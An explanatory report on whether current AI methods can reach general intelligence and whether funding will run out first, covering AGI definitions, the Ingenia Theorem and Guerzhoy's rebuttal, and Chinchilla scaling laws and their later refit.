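# Can current AI development reach general intelligence, and will the money run out first?

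## Two claims about why AI progress might stop short of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build one, and investors have put very large sums into the attempt. Sceptics make two separate claims about why it might fail. The infeasibility claim is that current methods cannot produce AGI, however much anyone spends on them. The capital claim is that current methods might produce AGI, but each advance costs more than the last, and customers and investors will stop paying before AGI is reached.

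Some critics make both claims. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complains that the systems are unreliable, and adds that even if they improve, they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being spent on them. Different evidence bears on each complaint, though the two are easy to confuse.

### The loop between money and capability

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), describes the company's growth as a flywheel. Money buys compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Compute and research yield stronger models, which make better products. More people pay for those products, and the revenue buys more compute. Friar measures OpenAI's compute by the electric power behind it, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about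 1.9 in 2025. Over the same years, annualized revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar takes this parallel growth as a sign that compute determines how fast revenue grows. The figures are equally consistent with revenue determining how fast compute grows, since a company whose sales triple can afford three times the compute.

Revenue is also only part of what drives this cycle. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) also lists private capital and commercial partnerships. Much of the compute bill has little to do with current sales. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a survey of the industry in a Hungarian business daily, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, 27% of it on serving paying customers. The rest went to training, research and free users, among other things.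 A capable model can therefore bring in money by raising expectations, before any customer pays for it.

In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was optimistic about both the technical and financial halves of the loop. He wrote that developers can apparently spend arbitrary amounts and get "continuous and predictable gains". He also held that the economic value of each step up in intelligence grows so steeply that there is no reason for exponentially rising investment to stop soon.

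The infeasibility claim is that the link from compute to capability fails. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told the *Guardian* that if AGI needs a different approach, enlarging present systems is like trying to reach the moon with taller ladders (Milmo, 2026, *‘We could hit a wall’*). The capital claim is that a later link fails, either from capability to revenue or from revenue and promise to new investment. It can be true even if the link from compute to capability holds.

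Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, told Milmo that progress could stall and that a financial crash could follow, though he called this unlikely. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital thinks only AGI can justify the spending that companies propose for the coming decade. If he is right, a technical limit will cut off funding as soon as investors recognize it. The analyst Benedict Evans disagrees. He argues that generative AI can remake advertising, search and software without anything like AGI, and that the sums are large but not impossible compared with the $600 billion a year spent on oil and gas extraction. On his view, funding could continue for years after hopes of reaching AGI had failed.

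### Which definition of AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997, and the researcher Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). People have never agreed on what it means. In 2023, a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the two sides of the debate over this claim largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted.

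*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It draws on psychometrics, the study of mental testing, to divide cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. A system that scores zero on that ability cannot score above 90% overall.

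François Chollet, who designs AI benchmarks, proposed a different definition of intelligence in 2019, which *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes as "skill-acquisition efficiency". This means roughly how little experience a system needs to become good at something new, given what it started with. Test scores measure skill, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes his argument that a developer can produce skill with enough training data. The thirty-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is rapid progress by the first definition but may be hardly any by Chollet's, depending on how much data and practice went into it.

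Suppose a company trained a system, at enormous cost, on examples of nearly every office job, and the system learned nothing after release. It would fall short of 100% on the ten-ability test and do badly on Chollet's measure. It might still do most of the office work that people now do, at least until the jobs changed, and plenty of firms would pay for it. A critic could then be right that the system lacked general intelligence without that mattering to an investor. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish their standard, human-level AI, from "economy-level" AI, and they don't claim to predict automation.

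This report defines AGI by cognitive work because the funding depends mostly on what work AI can do. This definition is open to an objection from *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), which argues that people differ so much in training, culture and tools that "human-level" has no fixed reference point. A test can avoid this problem by specifying the task and the person to compare against, such as a professional with a stated amount of experience.

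### What current methods are

With current methods, developers train large neural networks on recorded data, then by reinforcement learning, and have them reason at length and use tools. A neural network is a web of simple processing units with adjustable connections. In the first stage of training, the developer feeds it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

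Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The system tries out answers or actions, and training shifts it towards those that score well. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the scoring, because it can check whether an answer is correct or a program runs. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to plan a trip. Developers now train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more compute per question and helps most on hard problems. They also connect models to web browsers, memory files and other software to make agents that can pursue a task over many steps.

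The boundary of this category is unclear, so both sides can interpret the same result in their favor. If somebody reached AGI by adding a new kind of memory to a present-day network, a developer would call it a success for current methods, while a critic would call the memory the missing breakthrough. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) distinguishes gaps that developers can close within the present approach from structural gaps that the approach "as presently constituted" cannot close. This distinction depends on what counts as the present approach, so anyone who relies on it should say beforehand which additions would make a method new.

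One measure of what these systems can do is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems of late 2025 managed software tasks of just over two hours at 50% success, but only about 25 minutes at 80%. Because these figures differ so much, a time horizon means little without its success rate. Newer systems have gone well past both figures.

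### How strong the infeasibility claim is

The strongest form of the claim is that no machine could ever be an AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites the researcher Tim Dettmers as denying that anyone will ever reach it. Anyone who holds this view on principle has to explain what a brain does that no machine could do. *The Relativity of AGI* presents its objections as holding at any scale of training and after any future engineering, but they are objections to the one-sentence definition, and a faulty definition does not make AGI impossible. Even if "human-level" names no mathematical property, a machine might still be able to do an accountant's job.

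A more modest version of the claim is that such a machine could exist, but nobody could find it by learning from data with a feasible amount of computation. This is a mathematical claim that, if true, would rule out even learning methods nobody has invented yet. It therefore needs a proof, and the proof has to be about the problem developers actually face.

The most modest version is that current methods will not produce AGI within a stated period. Bader's remark about ladders fits this version once someone adds a date to it. Some of the OECD's scenarios for 2030, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce, fit it too. In one scenario from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, progress slows and AI systems are useful assistants that still lack a robust ability to learn new skills. In another, progress accelerates and AI systems match or surpass people on cognitive tasks. The analysis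 treats both as plausible.

If no machine can be an AGI, then nobody can train one, and current methods will not deliver one by 2030. The reverse inference is weaker, because we would learn little about other methods from ten years of failure with present networks. A single AGI, on an agreed definition, would refute all three versions if developers built it with current methods within the stated period. If they built it later or by some other method, it would refute the first version but might not refute the third.

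### How strong the capital claim is

How much a shortage of money would matter depends on how much of AI's progress comes from spending in the first place. An accounting identity separates the parts:

**effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency**

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how hardware turns dollars into arithmetic operations and algorithms turn those operations into performance. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much compute better methods save. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains that if each year's methods need half the compute of last year's for the same result, effective compute doubles every twelve months with no extra chips. This accounting is true by definition, but it doesn't determine how capable a given amount of effective compute makes a system, which is what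 the infeasibility claim is about.

Here is one year with round numbers, all of them illustrative:

| | This year | Next year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | $1 billion | $2 billion | 2× |
| Operations per dollar | 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 3 | 3× |
| Effective compute | 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 9× |

The threefold gain in efficiency is close to published estimates. Bengio and colleagues estimate about 3× a year for language models, with a possible range of 2× to 6×. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3×, but bases this on the falling price of running models, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

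*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The paper's own measure of algorithmic progress to the same accuracy was a factor of 10. Cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services and better use of the hardware also lowered the cost, so treating the whole fall as algorithmic efficiency would count those gains twice.

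Now hold spending at $1 billion. Effective compute still grows 4.5 times. Cut spending in half and it grows 2.25 times. To keep effective compute level, spending would have to fall to about $220 million, a cut of 78%. This is why the capital claim also comes in three strengths:

- **Growth slows.** Spending keeps rising, but less quickly, and progress loses some of its speed.
- **Growth stops.** Spending levels off or falls, and whatever progress remains comes from cheaper hardware and better algorithms.
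- **Progress stops.** Further advances are technically possible and nobody will finance them.

The arithmetic is too optimistic in treating the three factors as independent, because researchers need compute to try out new algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this dependence and derive that time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of compute. Under OpenAI's own projection of its compute, their model predicts that systems able to complete month-long tasks at 80% success will arrive seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. So even the mildest version of the capital claim could mean a long delay. Their model assumes that AI systems will not improve their own algorithms fast enough to make up for scarce compute, so someone who expects them to do so will not accept the seven-year estimate.

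*Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay replying to the AI 2027 forecast of April 2025, argues that a bear market would slow progress by forcing AI companies to turn from research to profitable products. One reply to the essay points out that frontier research already thrives at Google, which has its own profits, and that governments afraid of losing a race could also pay for it. The strongest version of the claim, that progress would stop, therefore requires much more than a bad year on the stock market. All of these funders would have to withdraw, and the improvements that need little money would have to stop too.

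### What makes either claim testable

A claim like this is testable if its proponent names a measurable quantity, a threshold, a date, and a result that would make them abandon the claim. That result is the hardest of the four to get. *What General Intelligence Requires* argues that rising benchmark scores are not evidence of general intelligence, because the available benchmarks don't cover everything it requires. That may well be true, but then someone has to specify a test that would cover everything.

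The claim "it's not real intelligence" can't be tested, because a person can keep making it whatever the system does. A sharper version might be that no system built with current methods will earn half the marks for long-term memory storage on the ten-ability test by the end of 2028. That claim could turn out false. It also uses a scale that some critics already accept, since Marcus co-wrote Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, under which a score of 100% means AGI.

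"The bubble will burst eventually" has no date, so a year without a crash can't disprove it, and there is no agreed measure of a burst. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record, while chipmakers and cloud companies were under pressure over their valuations and costs. Whether the bubble had burst depends on which of these you look at. A testable version would be that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together will spend less on data centers and chips in 2028 than in 2027.

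Investors have already made a prediction with most of the details needed to test it. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) cites a Bank of America survey in which 52% of fund managers predicted that at least one of the biggest suppliers of AI infrastructure would announce a spending cut within six months. They will have been wrong if none has done so by about May 2027. But even if they are right, that may not support the capital claim, because one company could cut its spending while the total rose.

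*Finance and AI Timelines* also predicted that the turn to profit would come within 12 to 18 months, or by roughly the autumn of 2026. It is hard to see such a turn at Anthropic, at least. According to Prothom Alo, the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 was nearly four times that of a year earlier, and most of it went on things other than serving paying customers. A defender can fairly answer that the forecast depended on a bear market that never came, which means the deadline can pass without proving the forecast wrong.

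Marcus's record is mixed. He says he warned in 2023 of price wars and elusive profits, and Anthropic did report an operating loss for the third quarter of 2026. He also warned that generative AI might prove a financial dud. Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion in that quarter, up 47% on the previous one, is evidence against a dud, but no outcome can refute the warning because he said only that it might happen.

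Testing these claims also requires knowing why progress slowed. Anthropic has delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and Világgazdaság reports the delay alongside proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow frontier development for safety. Anthropic had just raised a record sum, and nothing in that account points to a technical limit. Someone who looked only for a slowdown would have counted the delay as evidence for both claims.

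## Proofs that human-like intelligence cannot be learned from data

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that nobody can create a human-like mind by learning from data with a feasible amount of computation. The paper accepts that human thought is a form of computation, so it doesn't deny that a program with human-like behaviour could exist. It argues that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human until someone tests it rigorously.

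### Intractable problems and reductions

The proof belongs to computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose the size is n, and one method takes n² steps while another takes 2ⁿ. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the first method takes a few millionths of a second at n = 50, and the second takes about 13 days. At n = 100, the first takes 10 millionths of a second, and the second takes about 40 trillion years. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and intractable otherwise.

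Van Rooij and colleagues call NP-hard problems "intractable". A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a tractable method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, although this is unproven. The dispute over the theorem doesn't depend on whether they are right.

To show that a new problem is hard, theorists usually use a reduction, which shows that anyone who could solve the new problem quickly could also quickly solve one already known to be hard. For example, anyone with a machine that squares numbers can use it to multiply, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2. To multiply 7 by 5, they would calculate (144 − 49 − 25) / 2, which is 35. If multiplication were intractable, squaring would be too. This argument works only if the machine can square any number, because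 a machine that squares only a few particular numbers couldn't be used to multiply in general.

### The idealized engineer

The proof starts with a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows from a distribution D, which describes how people behave in different situations. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, both written as binary strings. The length of the situation's string, n, measures the situation's complexity. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant details, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method. The finished program only has to fit in the available memory, K.

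Dr. Ingenia also has to clear only a very low bar. With some small probability, the method must produce a program A that satisfies

**Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)**

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in s. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random guess is human-like 1% of the time, and the program has to beat 1% by a small margin, ε(n). This margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n.

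Real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia, much of it scraped from the internet without its context, and they want far more than a slight edge over guessing. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that the real problem is at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's, and therefore intractable if Dr. Ingenia's is.

### The reduction to a known hard problem

The old problem in this reduction is called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples, each consisting of a string and a single bit, 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts the bit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so different.

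Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, M. Anyone could then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the bits as behaviours.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.

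Each step is quick, so the whole procedure would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M cannot exist and call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

They also argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable needs a tractable way of finding it, which the theorem rules out. They reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece for the same reason. If engineers could tractably model language, perception and reasoning, and then tractably join the models, they would have a tractable route to the whole mind.

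### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof would rule out things computers already do. Guerzhoy points out that one could replace "AGI" throughout with "image recognition in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the structure of the mathematics. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. Someone might reply that the networks succeeded even though the problem is intractable, so Guerzhoy also gives a simpler task, learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would imply that this is intractable too, which is obviously false.

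He traces the error to D, which stands for two different things. In the informal argument, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, M has to learn from whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which may have nothing to do with people. The paper's appendix therefore requires M to work "regardless of the distribution", provided that a computer can sample from it efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour doesn't need to work on every such distribution.

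The proof and the conclusion therefore make different claims:

- **What the proof shows:** for every tractable learning method, there is some distribution that it cannot learn.
- **What the conclusion needs:** no tractable learning method can learn the distribution of human behaviour.

Guerzhoy notes that the first claim has long been familiar, citing 1984 work by Leslie Valiant. The second doesn't follow from it. He compares the mistake to a well-known case in logic. Deciding whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once is NP-hard in general, but easy if each condition involves only two variables, so nobody can call a particular list hard without looking at its structure.

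Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players mostly make legal moves, for example, so a learner can ignore any distribution in which they don't. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes too little, since it still allows distributions full of garbled strings that people are unlikely to produce.

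The two meanings of D also undermine the claim that Dr. Ingenia's problem is easier than the real one. Perfect data and a low bar for success make it easier, but having to handle any distribution may make it harder, and van Rooij and colleagues haven't ruled that out.

### A cryptographic example

Suppose a sealed box contains a secret 128-bit key. The box takes a string of 256 zeros and ones, combines it with the key using a cryptographic function, and returns a single bit. A short, fast program could reproduce the box perfectly, because it would need only the function and the key. But a learner who sees a million inputs and outputs without knowing the key will guess the next output correctly only about half the time, because cryptographers design these functions to leave no exploitable pattern. Trying every key would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion keys a second, and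 there are far too many possible inputs to memorize.

A second box could return 1 if more than half of the 256 digits are ones, and 0 otherwise. This is a small version of Guerzhoy's brightness task. A learner that counts the ones has to find only the cutoff. Among a thousand random examples, about 50 will contain exactly 128 ones and about 50 exactly 129, so the learner can find the cutoff exactly and make no more mistakes.

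A computer can sample from either box efficiently, so a method that worked "regardless of the distribution" would have to learn both. The first box shows why no such method is likely to exist, but it doesn't make the second box any harder to learn. It also has no bearing on human behaviour unless someone shows that that behaviour is similarly patternless.

### Whether anyone could repair the proof

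Guerzhoy describes several barriers to a better proof of this kind but does not claim that such a proof is impossible. First, it would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour, because nobody can reduce a mathematical problem to one about human behaviour without describing that behaviour mathematically.

One way to avoid this would be to find a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. Following algorithms is a candidate, since people can do it and some algorithms produce outputs like those of the first box. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is limited. They often use pen and paper, and a record of the intermediate steps could make learning much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, learning may be impossible, but only for an uninteresting reason. People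 may also carry out only algorithms close to those already known, and a learner whose training data included the code for these could run it.

The remaining barrier is inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. The learner that counted ones had a bias that suited the second box perfectly. Convolutional networks, which succeeded on ImageNet, have a bias that suits photographs. A repaired proof would have to show that human behaviour is intractable to learn whatever bias engineers could give a machine. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find a good bias for AGI, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

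His reply defeats the proof, but the conclusion could still be true. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) finds similar gaps in other sceptical arguments. Even those that can be stated formally are far from proof, usually because the cognitive science is too undeveloped or because a worst-case result doesn't settle how hard the average case is. A 2026 preprint on "compound infeasibility" also starts from this dispute. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further, claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human ability. That is too strong, since modern encryption depends on problems that are hard in practice.

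### Whether people could learn from one another

Children see only a small sample of what people do, yet they learn to behave in human-like ways far more often than chance. This would be hard to explain if the theorem applied to real human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues let Dr. Ingenia use any means of producing the program, and they grant that human cognition is computation, so a child's brain should count as one of those means. The paper's main text doesn't address this objection.

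A defender could say that children don't start from nothing, because evolution has given them brains suited to human life. This is surely part of the explanation, but it implies that the right inductive bias makes the problem tractable. The theorem would then not rule out a machine with a suitable bias, although finding one might be very difficult.

Another possible answer is that children learn by asking questions and trying things out, as well as by watching. Some functions that are hard to learn from a fixed set of examples become easy for a learner who can choose what to ask. But machines can also learn this way, and already do in reinforcement learning.

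Van Rooij and Guest returned to the subject in a 2026 article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. In Radboud University's account of the article, Guest argues that predicting what people do is different from explaining it. That may be a good reason for psychologists not to treat AI models as theories of the mind, but the distinction doesn't support the theorem, which concerns whether a program can match human behaviour. A program that did so would meet Dr. Ingenia's standard even if it didn't explain that behaviour.

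### Older impossibility results

Researchers had proved many other limits relevant to AI before this dispute. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort them into five families. Deduction covers limits on what anyone can prove or compute, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Turing's undecidability results. Indistinguishability covers cases where the data no longer contain the information needed to recover what produced them. Induction covers limits that arise because many models can fit the same finite set of observations. It includes the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Tradeoffs are cases where several desirable properties cannot all hold at once, as in Arrow's theorem on voting. Intractability covers problems that would take too much time or memory, and the Ingenia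 Theorem belongs here, although its subject is induction. None of these results shows that machines cannot be intelligent, and Brcic and Yampolskiy assume that intelligent behaviour is computable. They also warn that some of the theorems rest on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply. For example, a learner can do better than the average in the No Free Lunch theorems when the problems it faces share some structure.

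### Measuring how learnable human behaviour is

Mathematicians can settle whether the theorem follows from its definitions, but whether real human behaviour is as hard to learn as the theorem's worst cases is partly an empirical question. Researchers could test this by choosing one kind of behaviour, such as replying in a conversation, and measuring how many examples and how much compute a learner needs to beat chance by a fixed margin as the situations gradually become more complex. If these requirements kept multiplying with each small increase in complexity, that would support van Rooij and colleagues, whereas growth like a modest power of n would count against them, at least for that behaviour.

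Written language provides some evidence that existing systems do better than chance. Suppose a language model chooses the next piece of text from 50,000 options, 500 of which a person might plausibly write. A random choice would be human-like 1% of the time, and models that write fluent pages clearly do much better. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless hold that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, citing research in which neural networks differ from people in vision and speech recognition. These differences are real, but a system can differ from people in many situations and still do far better than chance.

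The theorem describes what happens as n grows indefinitely, so success on today's problems can't refute it. For the same reason, it doesn't establish the size at which learning would need more resources than we have. The prediction that nobody will build a human-like system in the next few decades does depend on particular sizes and resource requirements, so measurements can count against it.

The choice of behaviour to test also matters. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) describes an experiment on the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several. People made very different judgments in virtual reality than they did when reading about it. A model that predicts written answers might fail to predict what people do in richer settings, so a fair test would have to include both. The best evidence for van Rooij and colleagues' argument would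 be an ordinary human ability that people still manage as situations become more complex, but on which every machine learner ends up doing no better than chance.

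## How much improvement additional computing power buys

Researchers have measured how fast models improve at predicting human writing as their resources grow. They summarize the results in scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and training compute. Altman was relying on these formulas when he wrote that spending on AI brings predictable gains. The formulas do show steady improvement, but each further gain requires a much larger increase in resources. They also measure only how well a model predicts text, which is different from how useful it is.

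### The Chinchilla formula

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models. The smallest had 70 million parameters, the adjustable connections of a neural network, and the largest had more than 16 billion. The models trained on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One formula fitted the results well:

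**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. It is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure what comes after "She named the dog".
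- A/N^α is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error that comes from limited training data. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink.

The last two terms sum to the reducible error, L − E. People call the formula the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the same team built to test it.

### What it costs to halve the error

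Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, so the compute is C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed budget, a developer who wants a larger model has to train it on less text. Making the model 1% larger shrinks the size term by about α%, while cutting the text by 1% raises the data term by about β%. At the best split these two effects cancel:

**α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β**

The two terms therefore keep the same proportion as the budget grows, and a developer who wants to halve the reducible error has to halve both. Halving the size term takes a model 2^(1/α) times as large, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/β) times as much text. Compute depends on the product of size and text, so it has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/α + 1/β). For improvements of any size, the rule is

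**L − E is proportional to 1/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)**

The answer depends heavily on the exponents, and the original ones were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of each dot in a published chart, and refitted the formula. The table gives the growth needed to halve the reducible error under each set of exponents.

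| Fit | α | β | Model size | Training text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 7.7× | 11.4× | 88× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.3× | 6.7× | 49× |

If the 2022 exponents are rounded to 0.34 and 0.28, as the paper printed them, the first compute figure becomes 91×. Moving both of the refit's exponents up or down by one standard error gives a range of about 40× to 60×.

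The 2022 fit was wrong because the team's software stopped adjusting the exponents too early, as a lead author later confirmed. The paper had shown signs of a problem. Its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500. Its exponents also implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla used 20, which is consistent with the refit.

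Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the refitted formula, its loss is 1.974, which is the sum of a floor of 1.817, 0.082 from the model's limited size, and 0.075 from its limited data. Using 49 times as much compute would halve the combined size and data terms, but total loss would fall only 4%, to 1.896. This is equivalent to reducing the model's uncertainty from a choice among 7.2 equally likely tokens to a choice among 6.7. For a perfect predictor, the figure would still be 6.2. Halving the two terms again would take another factor of 49, or about 2,400 times the original compute.

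### What researchers have learned since 2022

The Chinchilla formula corrected advice from 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues told developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the change in advice was equivalent to multiplying compute by between 1.75 and 4, with the largest gains for the largest models.

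Developers no longer closely follow the Chinchilla recipe of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained for longer can be just as good and much cheaper to run. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *So far, bigger and bigger language models have proven more and more capable*, give the example of Meta's Llama 3. Its 8-billion-parameter version used 20 times as much training compute as the original Llama of about the same size. It trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

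The numbers also depend on the data and the fitting method. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that the ideal model size for Gopher's computing budget was 40 billion parameters under one dataset and fitting method, and 73 billion under a different dataset and method. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that such choices can change a paper's conclusions and that many papers leave out the details needed to check them. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. On predictions far outside the range used for fitting, its error was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's in one test but almost the same in another.

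The figure of 49 is therefore only an estimate. Diminishing returns are much better established than any particular exponent. All of these formulas also describe only the first stage of training, on recorded data, and don't cover the reinforcement learning and long reasoning that developers have since added.

### From prediction error to useful ability

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to extrapolating from scaling laws would hold even if the exponents were exactly right. The laws predict a model's loss, a measure of its errors in guessing the next word, but users care whether the model can fix a program or summarize a contract. Larger models have gained new abilities like these, which researchers call emergent abilities, but no law predicts which ability will appear at which loss. In the forum discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a commenter made the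 same point about an older measure of text prediction. The commenter described a model scoring 0.90 as "largely useless" and said nothing about a drop to 0.80 makes it obvious that a model will be useful.

Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) reports on research arguing that abilities only seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score them. Suppose a model has to add two numbers whose sum has ten digits, and an error in one digit doesn't affect the others. If the model gets each digit right 70% of the time, it gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 90% per digit that rises to 35%, and at 98% to 82%. Scoring only whole answers therefore makes gradual improvement on each digit look like a sudden new ability.

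This explains some of the jumps, but it helps less with forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an ability becomes predictable once someone finds a measure that changes smoothly, but they argue that such measures are hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills. Correct digits are easy to count, but running a company's accounts has no obvious equivalent measure.

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish the testable claim that error falls with compute as a power law from the claim that new cognitive abilities will emerge as error falls. They argue that the second claim isn't testable because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when.

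Critics also point to small models that beat large ones. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* summarizes the case made by researcher Sara Hooker, whose examples include the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperforming the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. This is good evidence that parameter count is a poor guide to ability. It is weaker evidence that compute is one too, because a small model can use a lot of compute by training for longer, as Llama 3 did.

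The best-known disappointment is GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. A few months earlier, news reports had described problems with the next generation of models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, *Is AI progress slowing down?*, 2024). OpenAI began to retire GPT-4.5 in April and shut it down in July (Lockwood, *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, 2026). The scaling law may still have held, because a model can achieve the lower loss that the law predicts and still not be worth the cost of running it.

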